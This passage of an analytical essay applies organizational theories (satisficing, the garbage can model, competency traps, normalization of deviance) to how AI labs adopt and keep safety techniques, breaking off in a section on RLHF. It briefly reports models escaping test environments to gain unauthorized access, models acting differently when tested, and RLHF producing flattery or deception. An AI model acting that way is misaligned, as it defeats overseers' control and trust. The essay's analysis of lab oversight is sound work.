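# Organizational decision theory and how AI labs choose safety techniques

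## What an AI lab decides when it picks a safety technique

Organizational decision theory is the study of how companies, public agencies and other organizations make choices when they lack the time and information to compare every option. Frontier AI labs, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They make this kind of choice whenever they pick a safety technique, which is a method for making a model behave as intended, checking that it does, or limiting the harm if it does not.

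A lab may keep a safety technique for years because it has evidence that the technique works. It may also keep it out of habit, because the staff know the method, already have the tools for it, and have had no reason to look for another. Other possible reasons are that rivals use it, that a law or a published promise requires it, or that the person who wanted to replace it has left. These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside the lab. Organizational theorists have described several ways in which a choice can fail to follow the evidence, such as when people stop at the first option that is good enough. Whether any of these applies to AI labs depends on what the labs choose among, who chooses, and how much they can learn afterwards.

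### How a model is made, and where safety comes in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. Then, during pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular way of using it.

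Post-training shapes how the model responds. Developers fine-tune the model on sample answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring process assigns that answer a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between post-training and evaluation (running tests on the model) until the results meet their specification. Because they stop when the model passes, the method they used may not be the best available. They then combine the model with a chat interface, web access and other software, release it, and keep updating it based on how people use it.

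Safety techniques come in at every stage, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a known weakness for each kind.

| Kind of technique | Example | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | RLHF rewards helpful and harmless answers | Too much optimizing for approval can produce flattery or deception |
| Test | A "red team" of experts attacks the model before release | Finding no problem does not show that the risk is low |
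| Monitoring | Software checks the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering | The text can be an unreliable guide to the model's behaviour |
| Filter | A separate program blocks harmful requests or answers | It costs extra computing, and some attacks get through |
| Written policy | The lab commits to stronger safeguards if a model passes a danger threshold | Outside checks on compliance are few |

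The main written policy is the safety framework, in which a lab states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research group that itself evaluates models, counted twelve companies with such a document in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first dates from September 2023. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, nine define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. The commitments typically take an if-then form. For example, if a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, then the lab must have stricter security and misuse controls in place.

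The "then" part of an if-then commitment often doesn't specify a technique. The glossary of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists measures that "may" count as deployment mitigations, ranging from safety post-training and monitoring to user verification and rewards for people who report flaws. A lab can keep a commitment like that for years while changing every method it uses to meet it.

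### Who decides

"Adopting" a technique can mean that researchers try it, that engineers use it on a released model, or that the company promises it in a policy. In practice, a lab may do one of these without the others. Researchers have published methods in which AI assistance helps people judge complicated answers, but nobody outside the labs knows how much these methods are used to train the most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Google DeepMind has promised to add safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, for high-risk internal uses of certain models if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. Outsiders can't tell from that promise whether the monitoring is running today.

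The labs have published most about the second decision, taken at release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, as the OpenAI Foundation noted when the researcher Paul Christiano joined it. The framework does not name the advisory group's members, according to the news report *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025). When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general legally obliged its directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns, in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

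At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings on a new model, colleagues comment, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides how the model changes the company's risk assessment. Anthropic calls this decision the "ultimate determination" in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. (A system card is the document a lab publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards.) According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind, and a council of Google's senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on longer-term risks. The governance section of the lab's safety framework is a single paragraph that mentions neither body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside commentary, calls that section thin.

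These procedures help determine whether a model is safe enough to release. They have little effect on the earlier choice among training methods, which research and post-training teams presumably make among themselves. Policy changes follow another process. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, several named officials, including the Head of Preparedness and the General Counsel, may propose a change, but the legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the company needs. Material changes go to a board committee and are recorded in a public changelog. A technique written into this kind of document could remain there after it stops being useful, just because removing it requires more approvals than keeping it.

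### Why feedback on safety methods is weak

The most severe harms that these policies address have not occurred. For OpenAI, they include any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to which a model materially contributes, and its categories include biological attacks and models that people can no longer shut down. A year without a biological attack doesn't show that a lab's safeguard works, because the safeguard could be useless and no capable attacker may have tried. Labs can learn from smaller failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Associated Press).

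Labs judge safety techniques by tests, which are proxies for real harms. OpenAI itself calls them proxies, and describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Test results can differ greatly from how a model behaves in use. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models also behave differently when the situation looks like a test, so a passing result is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

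Better tests take time, and models improve in the meantime. Anthropic (2026) described this problem with biological risk when it introduced the third version of its safety framework. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company therefore supported a large wet-lab trial, which involves physical laboratory work. The results remained ambiguous, in part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A lab in that position has to make its decision using results from an older model or no results at all.

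The most direct way to learn what a safeguard contributes would be to remove it and observe what changes. Labs rarely do this in released models with safeguards against biological weapons, because it could endanger the public. Before release, Anthropic gives some outside testers versions of a model with and without its harmlessness training, which isolates the effect of that one method, but only on tests. After release, several safeguards operate at once, so a month without incidents doesn't show which of them mattered. Having a safeguard can also reduce the effort a lab puts into measuring whether it is needed. Anthropic explains that where its protections already keep a risk low, it may analyse in less detail whether the model has crossed the danger threshold.

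*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a forum post from March 2023, is an early statement of the whole problem. It examines a plan in which a lab uses weak AI to help make stronger AI safe, increasing the power step by step and stopping if the next step looks too dangerous. The post takes the technical part as given and asks whether a company could stop. It predicts that projects would have inertia, that employees who doubted the danger would pretend to follow the rules while working around them, and that others would quit for a less cautious employer.

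The author compared AI labs to hospitals, where everyone can see a death and wants to prevent it. One Iowa hospital group reported a large fall in serious safety events, but only after about eight years of sustained management effort, and the author was unsure whether to believe even that result. AI labs get less clear feedback and have less time. The author admits that the argument rests on analogy and personal experience of trying to change organizations, so it is better read as a set of predictions than as a finding. The author proposed rebuilding company culture around reliability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that draws on research into industrial disasters, warns that a safety culture grows out of how people work together, so a company cannot simply install one and expect a predictable drop in risk. The paper also warns that organizations absorbed in new features may neglect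 the weak signals that come before an accident.

Labs get much better feedback on speed than on safety. A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival, and it will know within weeks. But Anthropic says its framework worked as an internal "forcing function": staff had to build more accurate filters because the company had made them a condition of release. If that is right, a rule can partly substitute for feedback, at least in getting a safeguard built. However, this is the company's own account, and it does not show how much harm the filters prevent.

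### What the public record consists of

Outsiders must reconstruct these decisions from documents written for other purposes. Safety frameworks set out what labs intend to do, and labs increasingly use them to show legal compliance as well. OpenAI (2026), for example, presented its governance framework as explaining how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. Wording that satisfies a regulator may make the process sound more orderly than staff would say it is. No standard outside audits exist to check these accounts, and a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The commitments can also change, as when Anthropic introduced safety targets in 2026 that it described as public goals rather than hard commitments.

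System cards come closer to practice, but their length can give a false impression of openness. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a reviewer who reads these cards closely admitted to skipping parts of the 319-page card for those models. Anthropic ran most of the card's tests itself. The card's general description of post-training is one sentence that gives the aim but no method, and *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a news article on the release, lists training data and methods among the things the company did not disclose. Cards do occasionally give a reason for a decision. Anthropic writes that it prioritized broad coverage in Fable 5's new filters so that it could launch the model sooner, and that it would work on their precision afterwards.

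Research posts explain methods in far more detail. They mislead mainly because teams gain more from publishing successes than failures, and a published success may never reach a product. It is also hard to tell why a lab has stopped writing about a technique, which may have failed or worked well enough to become a trade secret.

Press reports and former employees provide information that official documents leave out, especially about motives. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, Huamani reported. Because Coxon worked at both companies, his account makes competition an explanation to take seriously whenever a lab's choice lacks an obvious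 technical reason. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and Coxon's complaint, as reported, was about competition in general, not the choice of any one technique. He did not answer the reporter's questions, and neither company responded immediately.

Contracts have further limited this part of the record. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post from December 2025, reports that Anthropic's severance agreements once contained concealed non-disparagement clauses, and that the company backed down only after the public criticized OpenAI for a similar practice. Anthropic later pledged not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, according to a version of its framework that METR quotes.

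## Three theories of how organizations choose, and what each predicts

Outsiders rarely learn why a lab chose a safety technique, but they can often find out which technique it adopted, when it changed course, and what had happened shortly before. Three theories of organizational choice predict different patterns in these facts. Bounded rationality describes choice by people who are short of time and information. The garbage can model describes choice in organizations with unclear goals and changing staff. The theory of exploration and exploitation describes how practice with one method makes an organization less likely to try others. James March, an American organization theorist, helped develop all three. He and his colleagues drew on business firms, universities and computer simulations rather than AI companies, so their theories provide only hypotheses about labs.

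### Stopping at good enough

In the textbook model of rational choice, a decision maker lists every option, works out the consequences of each, and picks the best. Herbert Simon objected that nobody has the time or knowledge to do this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed a simpler procedure. The decision maker divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, sets a price and accepts an offer that reaches it, without learning what later buyers would have paid. Simon later called this satisficing. The standard an option must meet is the aspiration level, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

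Under satisficing, the order in which people examine options can decide the outcome. If two training methods would both pass a lab's tests, the lab adopts the one its researchers tried first, even if the other is much better. The lab then has evidence that its method passes but none about how it compares with the other.

Simon's earlier book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) listed three limits on a person's rationality at work: skills and habits that no longer involve conscious thought, values and ideas of purpose, and knowledge relevant to the job. He was fairly confident that training, communication and a sensible division of tasks could make up for these limits. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, a 2019 essay on the book, argues that this confidence was misplaced. It objects that Simon assumed members would work toward common objectives, and that he paid too little attention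 to conflicts of interest. This matters for labs, where a safety team and a product team may want different things from the same release.

Richard Cyert and March gave conflict a larger place in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition whose members have different goals and limit conflict partly by attending to those goals one at a time. Such a firm looks for new methods mainly when its results fall below its target, or aspiration level, which Cyert and March called problemistic search. People first look near the symptom and the current solution, and look further away only if nothing nearby works. Their training and hopes also influence where they look. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), March summarized the rule that search slows when the best known option is somewhat above the target and increases when that option is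 below it.

Cyert and March also described how the target changes. Each new target is a weighted average of the previous target, the firm's latest result and the results of comparable firms. Suppose a lab wants its model to refuse 90% of a set of harmful requests, but the model refuses 80% and rivals' models refuse 70%. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, next year's target is 45 + 24 + 14 = 83%. If all the results stay the same, the target for the year after is 79.5%. The model's 80% now meets the target, so the lab stops searching for a better method even though the model has not improved.

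If labs decide this way, they would mostly change techniques after a visible failure, such as a widely shared trick for bypassing a model's safeguards. They would first adjust the existing method and stop work once the model passes. A better method published elsewhere would make little difference as long as the current one meets the target. Weak feedback on safety strengthens this prediction, because a lab that seldom sees its technique fail has little reason to look for another. It would be evidence against the theory if labs often replaced techniques that were still passing their tests.

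### Choice in a garbage can

Simon, Cyert and March all assumed that organizations start with a problem and then search for a solution. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) dropped that assumption in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. Drawing on studies of universities, they described "organized anarchies," whose members have inconsistent or poorly defined preferences, do not really understand how their own methods produce results, and move in and out of decisions as other demands on their time change. They claimed that every organization is partly like this, part of the time.

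Frontier labs seem to meet the condition about methods, since their researchers often cannot say why a training procedure changes a model as it does. It is less clear how well they meet the other two. Labs have formal release procedures with named officials, which should make participation steadier than in a university committee.

Cohen and colleagues pictured four streams that run more or less independently:

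- Problems are whatever people inside or outside the organization want it to deal with.
- Solutions are things that somebody already has to offer. A company may own a computer, for instance, before anyone has worked out what to use it for.
- Participants are the people who might take part, depending on what else they have to do.
- Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization has to produce a decision, such as signing a contract or hiring someone.

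Each choice opportunity resembles a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. At a lab, a release date would be a choice opportunity, the worry that a model deceives its users would be a problem, and a monitoring tool that a team has already built would be a solution. The decision then depends heavily on which problems and solutions people have raised by the release date.

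Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation to study what such a process would produce. Ten decision makers face ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods, with one choice and two problems arriving in each of the first ten. Each problem requires a set amount of effort, or "energy", and each choice requires the total energy of the problems attached to it. In every period, each decision maker and each problem goes to whichever available choice was closest to completion at the end of the previous period. Each choice accumulates the energy of the decision makers working on it, multiplied by 0.6, which represents the quality of the available solutions. The organization makes a choice as soon as its accumulated energy reaches the required amount.

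In the versions where all decision makers have equal energy, each supplies 0.55 units per period, or 0.33 after the multiplication. A moderately difficult problem requires 2.2 units. Three people working on a choice with one such problem supply 0.99 units per period, so they make the choice in the third period and solve the problem, which the paper calls a decision by resolution.

Suppose that after two periods, when the choice has accumulated 1.98 units, the problem moves to another choice that looks closer to completion. The requirement drops to zero, and the organization makes the original choice at once without solving the problem, which is called a decision by flight. A lab would do the same if it released a model after moving an unresolved concern to the review of the next model. In a decision by oversight, people make a choice quickly while all the relevant problems are attached to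 other choices, so nobody considers them.

The simulation had 324 versions, which differed in the difficulty of the problems, the rules on which problems and which people could join which choices, the distribution of energy among people, and the order of arrival. Even with the hardest problems, there was just enough energy to solve all twenty. But on average the organization made nine of its ten choices and solved fewer than eight of its twenty problems. Only 40% of the choices resolved anything, and that figure is generous because it includes choices made after some of their problems had left.

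The organization resolved problems in 55% of its choices when problems were easy, 30% when they were moderate and 36% when they were hard. That share was 26% when any problem could attach to any choice, and 58% when each problem could attach to only one. But no set of rules did well on every measure. Restricting which choices problems could attach to generally left fewer problems in dispute, but it left more unattended and, in most cases, slowed decisions. In versions that ranked choices by importance, the organization made 86% of the important early choices by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant early ones.

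This last result is worrying if it applies to labs, because a major model release is the kind of choice to which everyone brings their problems. A safety review with a fixed agenda, however, resembles the version in which each problem can be raised in only one place, where resolution was most common. The simulation therefore gives no single forecast for labs, but it suggests that the rules for raising a concern could matter as much as the amount of effort available.

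### What is left of the model after its critics

Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001), in *Recycling the Garbage Can*, reran the original simulation and concluded that it was incompatible with the theory. In the 1972 text, people, problems and solutions come together partly by chance, but in the simulation, decision makers and problems moved in lockstep. The three critics also concluded that the verbal theory on its own was too imprecise to build on.

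*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* had faulted Simon for seeing too much order in organizations, and the program also had too much order. *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2008) traces this order to the rule for picking a choice. Every decision maker and every problem used the same rule, so they all tended to pick the same choice. When the problems left a choice, the decision makers left in the same period, so the program recorded a decision that no one was present to make. Solutions, supposedly one of the four streams, existed only as the coefficient of 0.6.

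Johan Olsen, who co-wrote the original paper, replied that the design was meant to convey how members of an organization keep meeting the same problems without solving them. Fioretti and Lomi rightly find this unsatisfactory, since the original paper presented that pattern as a result of the simulation, and a pattern is not a finding if the programmer built it in. In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (2002), Olsen also rejected the critics' plan for repairing the theory as alien to the spirit of the work. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the garbage can is a model to test or a way of looking at organizations.

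Fioretti and Lomi tried to settle part of it by rebuilding the simulation with people, choices, solutions and problems as separate items that move at random. They reproduced five of the eight findings they list from 1972. Most decisions solved no problem, and important choices were the least likely to solve any. Harder problems made the organization less effective, some problems went unsolved for a long time, and people kept running into the same problems. They did not reproduce the finding that important problems get solved first, or two others about neglected choices and organizational structure.

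The main finding, that oversight is frequent, survives in the rebuilt version, but it follows almost directly from the assumption of random movement. A decision by oversight requires a person, a choice and a solution to land on the same square, while a decision by resolution requires a problem to land there too. As the paper points out, four things coincide less often than three. The result doesn't show whether people in a real organization move between decisions in anything like this random way.

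In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) replaced the simulated decision makers with human volunteers. Groups of four faced eight choices and sixteen problems over ten periods, and repeated the exercise ten times. Most people behaved as the 1972 program assumed, working on whatever looked closest to completion. The others behaved in varied ways, which helped the groups coordinate when they were uncertain but hindered group learning. The experiment supports the assumption about how people allocate effort, but it can't show that problems move around real organizations, because the experimenters set the rules for how the problems moved.

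This disorder may not be harmful, since chance combinations expose an organization to options that an orderly search would miss. Ganz (2024), in *Conflict, Chaos, and the Art of Institutional Design*, found in a simulation that chaotic decisions could help executives escape a mediocre strategy, provided that the organization judged nearby alternatives one after another and its internal conflict was not too extreme. Ganz (2021), in *Adaptive Rationality, Garbage Cans, and the Policy Process*, reached a similar result for legislatures, but stressed that it depends on the task. Fioretti and Lomi (2010), in *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice*, found that postponing a decision or handing it to a colleague need not damage the organization as a whole. These results also come from simulations, but they are enough to show that a lab that picked a technique through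 an accident of timing may still have picked a good one.

The garbage can model makes the weakest predictions of the three theories. Knudsen and colleagues note that its verbal form is compatible with a very wide range of behaviour. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (Bendor and Shotts, 2012) presents versions that make testable predictions, but these predictions depend on how far members' preferences conflict, what members attend to and how often they make errors. Outsiders can't observe any of these at a lab.

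The model's claim about timing remains usable. If the model is right about labs, they should adopt techniques because those techniques were ready when a decision was due, often after being built for another purpose. Changes should cluster around deadlines and around people joining or leaving. A case would count against the model if the lab first identified a problem, then compared several methods, and would plausibly have chosen the same one regardless of who took part in the decision.

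### March's simulated organization

March asked how an organization should divide its effort between exploration, which means trying new methods, and exploitation, which means using and refining the ones it has. An organization that only explores runs many experiments without getting good at anything, while one that only exploits can settle permanently on a poor method. March argued that ordinary learning pushes organizations toward exploitation because the returns from exploitation come sooner and are more certain. The returns from basic research, for example, are slower, less certain and more widely spread than those from product development.

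His paper tests part of this idea by simulating a simple organization. The simulated world has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about every feature. The organization also has a "code", which is the set of beliefs embodied in its procedures, norms and rules. At the start, the people's beliefs are random and the code has no opinions.

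People and the code then learn from each other. Wherever the code holds a belief that differs from a person's, the person in each period adopts it with probability p₁, the rate of socialization. The code, in turn, learns from the people who are right about more features than it is. If most of that group disagree with the code about a feature, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here p₂ is the code's learning rate, and k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p₂ is 0.5 and k is 3, for example, the probability is 0.875.

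Eventually everyone shares the code's beliefs, right or wrong, and learning stops. March measured how much of reality the code had right by then, averaging over 80 runs for each setting. Organizations knew the most when the code learned quickly from people and people learned slowly from the code. Fast socialization helps each newcomer at first, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average person. But the code can only learn from people who disagree with it. If they all conform within a few periods, the correct beliefs that only they held are lost before the code can learn them.

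At the same average rate of socialization, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners knew more at any given moment. Nobody therefore has a personal reason to learn slowly, and March doubted that people would arrive at the best mixture on their own. In a lab, the slow learner might be a researcher who keeps working with an unfashionable method while colleagues build their careers on the standard one.

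Staff turnover is another source of disagreement. In a further version, each person had some chance of leaving in each period and being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. Turnover reduced what the organization knew when socialization was slow, but a moderate amount improved the code when socialization was fast, because a few newcomers happened to be right about something the code had wrong.

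Turnover made the biggest difference when the world kept changing. March gave each feature a 2% chance of reversing in each period, so about six of the 30 reversed every ten periods. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose and then fell to the level of guessing, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed the changes. When each person had a 10% chance of leaving per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout. This version is probably the closest to a lab's situation, because AI models change fast.

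Two of the model's assumptions make it hard to apply to safety techniques. The first is that the code learns only from people who are better informed, which requires the organization to recognize them. A lab with weak feedback on safety may be unable to tell which of its dissenters is right, and more dissenters would then help less than they do in the simulation. The second assumption is that newcomers have random beliefs. March warned that turnover does much less good if recruits already share the code's beliefs, and frontier labs recruit from one another.

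With those reservations, the theory predicts that a lab will put a growing share of its effort into improving its established techniques, and that its staff's views on them will converge over time. New approaches should come disproportionately from newcomers and from groups that work somewhat separately from the rest of the lab. When experienced staff leave, the lab could lose knowledge that nobody had written down, or it could become freer to adopt a method that they had resisted.

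### How a worse method can keep winning

Barbara Levitt and March described the most relevant danger, which they called a competency trap, in *Organizational Learning* (1988). An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and becomes better at it. It then gets too little practice with a superior procedure to make it worth using.

In an invented example, a lab uses an established technique that yields 0.70 units of safety benefit per release. A rival technique yields 0.90 units multiplied by the lab's skill with it, which starts at 0.60 and rises by 0.05 with each use until it reaches 1.

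| Use of the rival | Skill | Yield of the rival | Total gain or loss compared with the established technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.540 | −0.160 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.585 | −0.275 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.630 | −0.345 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.675 | −0.370 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.720 | −0.350 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.765 | −0.285 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.810 | −0.175 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.855 | −0.020 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.900 | +0.180 |

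The rival technique outperforms the established one from its fifth use, but doesn't make up for its early losses until the ninth. A lab that looks only one release ahead compares 0.54 with 0.70 and keeps the established technique. It faces the same comparison at the next release because it has gained no skill with the rival. It therefore never switches, even though each decision is based on accurate figures.

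The trap is harder to escape if practice also improves the established technique. If that technique's yield rises by only 0.01 with each release, the rival overtakes it at the sixth use instead of the fifth, and makes up for its early losses at the eleventh instead of the ninth.

Keeping the current technique is sometimes the right choice, though. Suppose the lab expects a new kind of model to make both techniques obsolete after six releases. Switching would then leave it 0.285 units worse off, and it would never recover the loss. A lab that had thought this through would behave the same as one that had never looked past the next release. You could tell them apart only by their internal documents or by what they did when the time horizon changed.

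The lab also has an easier way out of the trap. The rival beats 0.70 once skill exceeds about 0.78, so a research team could practise on models the company does not plan to release and hand the technique over once the team's skill passes that level. It is therefore important to check the cases for a separate research effort. Such an effort gives a lab some protection against the trap, provided that the people who choose techniques for released models pay attention to it.

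Jerker Denrell and March described a related mechanism, the hot stove effect, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They named it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly. If a good method does badly at first, through bad luck or lack of practice, they stop using it, so they never get the results that would correct their impression. If a poor method does well at first, they keep using it and discover the mistake from its later results. So the errors that last are mostly rejections of good methods. In the invented example, a lab that tries the rival once sees 0.54 and drops it, but it would have needed five trials to see the rival win.

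The hot stove effect applies to abandoned techniques as much as to surviving ones. When a lab drops a method after disappointing results, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders (discussed in a later section), it matters how long the lab tried the method and whether anyone kept testing it afterwards. But most methods that start badly are bad, so a lab that tried each of them for nine releases would waste most of its effort. In safety work, poor early results could also harm users.

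### Other reasons a technique might last

The simplest alternative is that the technique works and the lab knows it. A lab acting on good evidence can look the same for years as one acting out of habit, because people also get used to well-tested methods. New results should reveal the difference. A lab that follows evidence ought to use a technique less after a fair test goes against it, and ought to be able to say in advance what sort of result would have that effect.

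A lab may also keep or drop a technique as a deliberate strategy against competitors. In March's second model, several organizations compete, and each one's performance varies around an average. With a single rival, only the average matters. With more rivals, variability helps an organization that needs to come first, because an exceptional result wins where a reliably good one does not. Variability hurts an organization that mainly wants to avoid coming last.

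This suggests that a lab trying to build the most capable model has a reason to gamble on unfamiliar training methods. The same lab may want predictable safety techniques, because there it mainly wants to avoid having the worst accident. It could therefore keep a familiar safety technique deliberately. Competition could also lead a lab to drop a safeguard that drives away customers, regardless of the evidence on the safeguard's benefits. In either case, the lab's decisions should respond to what rivals do, and it may change techniques without any new finding about safety.

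Organizations can also choose by imitation, which requires less calculation. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organizations facing uncertainty copy others that they regard as successful or legitimate. AI labs face plenty of uncertainty, and staff who move between companies take methods with them. If imitation explains a technique's adoption, labs should adopt it soon after a prominent rival does, without much testing of their own. Imitation is difficult to distinguish from a response to evidence, since a lab can reasonably assume that its rival tested the technique first. But if every lab assumes this, an untested technique can become standard across the industry.

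The last explanation, the normalization of deviance, is that standards slip. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed it from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the people in charge became more inclined to accept the erosion. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe.

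*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to frontier labs. It compares *Challenger* with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and identifies four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organizational structure that keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, and the gradual loss of independent oversight. It finds all four at AI labs. For example, when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. Labs also write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, which the paper compares to Boeing employees certifying Boeing aircraft on behalf of the regulator.

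If this happens, a lab could follow every step of its safety procedures and still become less safe. The lab would keep using a technique because nothing terrible had happened while it was in use. The record of safe use grows longer every month, so it is easy to mistake for good evidence.

Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy and acknowledge its limits. They chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. Presumably many organizations loosen a rule, suffer no harm, and are right to have loosened it. The seals on a rocket are also easier to inspect than the behaviour of a model, and people at AI labs know more about these dangers than NASA's managers did at a similar stage. They accept that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety frameworks are consistent with normalization,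 but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

The paper does propose a way to tell learning from slipping standards. If labs are learning, changes to their policies should follow new information about safety. If their standards are slipping, changes should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive over time. This is the paper's most practical suggestion, but the results will often be unclear because labs release models so frequently that almost any revision comes soon after both a rival's launch and some new safety result. A lab may also loosen a rule for a good reason, such as finding that a danger was smaller than it had feared. The test works best where a lab stated its reasons at the time and outsiders can check them against what it knew.

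### Five questions for each case

A lab's continued use of a technique doesn't by itself show why the lab keeps it, because every explanation above predicts persistence. A technique will last if it works and the lab has checked, but also if it meets a low target, if no occasion for reconsidering it comes up, if the lab has practised nothing else, if rivals use it too, or if it has been lucky. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Ten years of use are about as likely under habit as under good evidence, so they don't favour either explanation. Abandonment is also ambiguous, because a lab may drop a good method after a few bad trials.

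The cases below therefore rely on five questions about how a lab made its decision. Labs publish only part of what they know, so a missing answer counts as unknown, not as a no.

1. **Did the lab compare the technique with a baseline before deciding?** A baseline is the simple or existing method that a new one has to beat. A lab that satisfices can show that its technique passed a test, but only a comparison shows that it was the better choice. The comparison also has to be fair. If the lab has used one method for years and the other for a week, it may be measuring its own skill.

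2. **Did negative results change how the lab used the technique?** This is the most direct test of habit. If a technique keeps its place after several bad results and the lab gives no reason, evidence is probably not what keeps it there. A lab could still have a good reason, for instance that every alternative did worse. For a technique that the lab dropped, the question is whether it collected enough results to rule out bad luck and lack of practice.

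3. **Did labs with the same evidence decide alike?** If two labs had read the same studies and made opposite choices, then something besides those studies must have affected at least one of them, such as its products, its staff or its tolerance for risk. Agreement is harder to interpret. It fits good evidence, but it also fits imitation, so the order in which the labs acted and the tests each one ran for itself become important.

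4. **Did the change follow evidence, or did it follow people, deadlines and rivals?** A change soon after a new result suggests learning. If it came soon after a resignation, a release date or a competitor's launch, the garbage can model or competition becomes more plausible. Coming first does not make an event the cause, however, and a new head of research may act on evidence that the previous one had ignored.

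5. **Did the lab set its standard before it saw the result?** If it did, the technique could have failed. If it chose or moved the standard afterwards, passing means much less, because aspiration levels tend to drift toward whatever an organization is already achieving. Some later changes are legitimate, as when a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. In that case the lab should be able to explain what was wrong with the test without referring to its own score.

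## Why training on human preferences has lasted

Since at least 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train assistants toward answers that people prefer. They have kept using it even though researchers have known for most of that time that people sometimes prefer wrong answers. That makes RLHF a natural first case for the five questions, but an awkward one, because the labs have replaced so many parts of the method that it takes some work to say what has lasted.

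### How the training works

RLHF is useful when people can recognize a good answer but can't write a formula for one. The lab first has the model write several answers to the same prompt and pays a labeler to rank them. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

The lab then fits a reward model to these comparisons. This is a second network that gives any answer a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like chess ratings:

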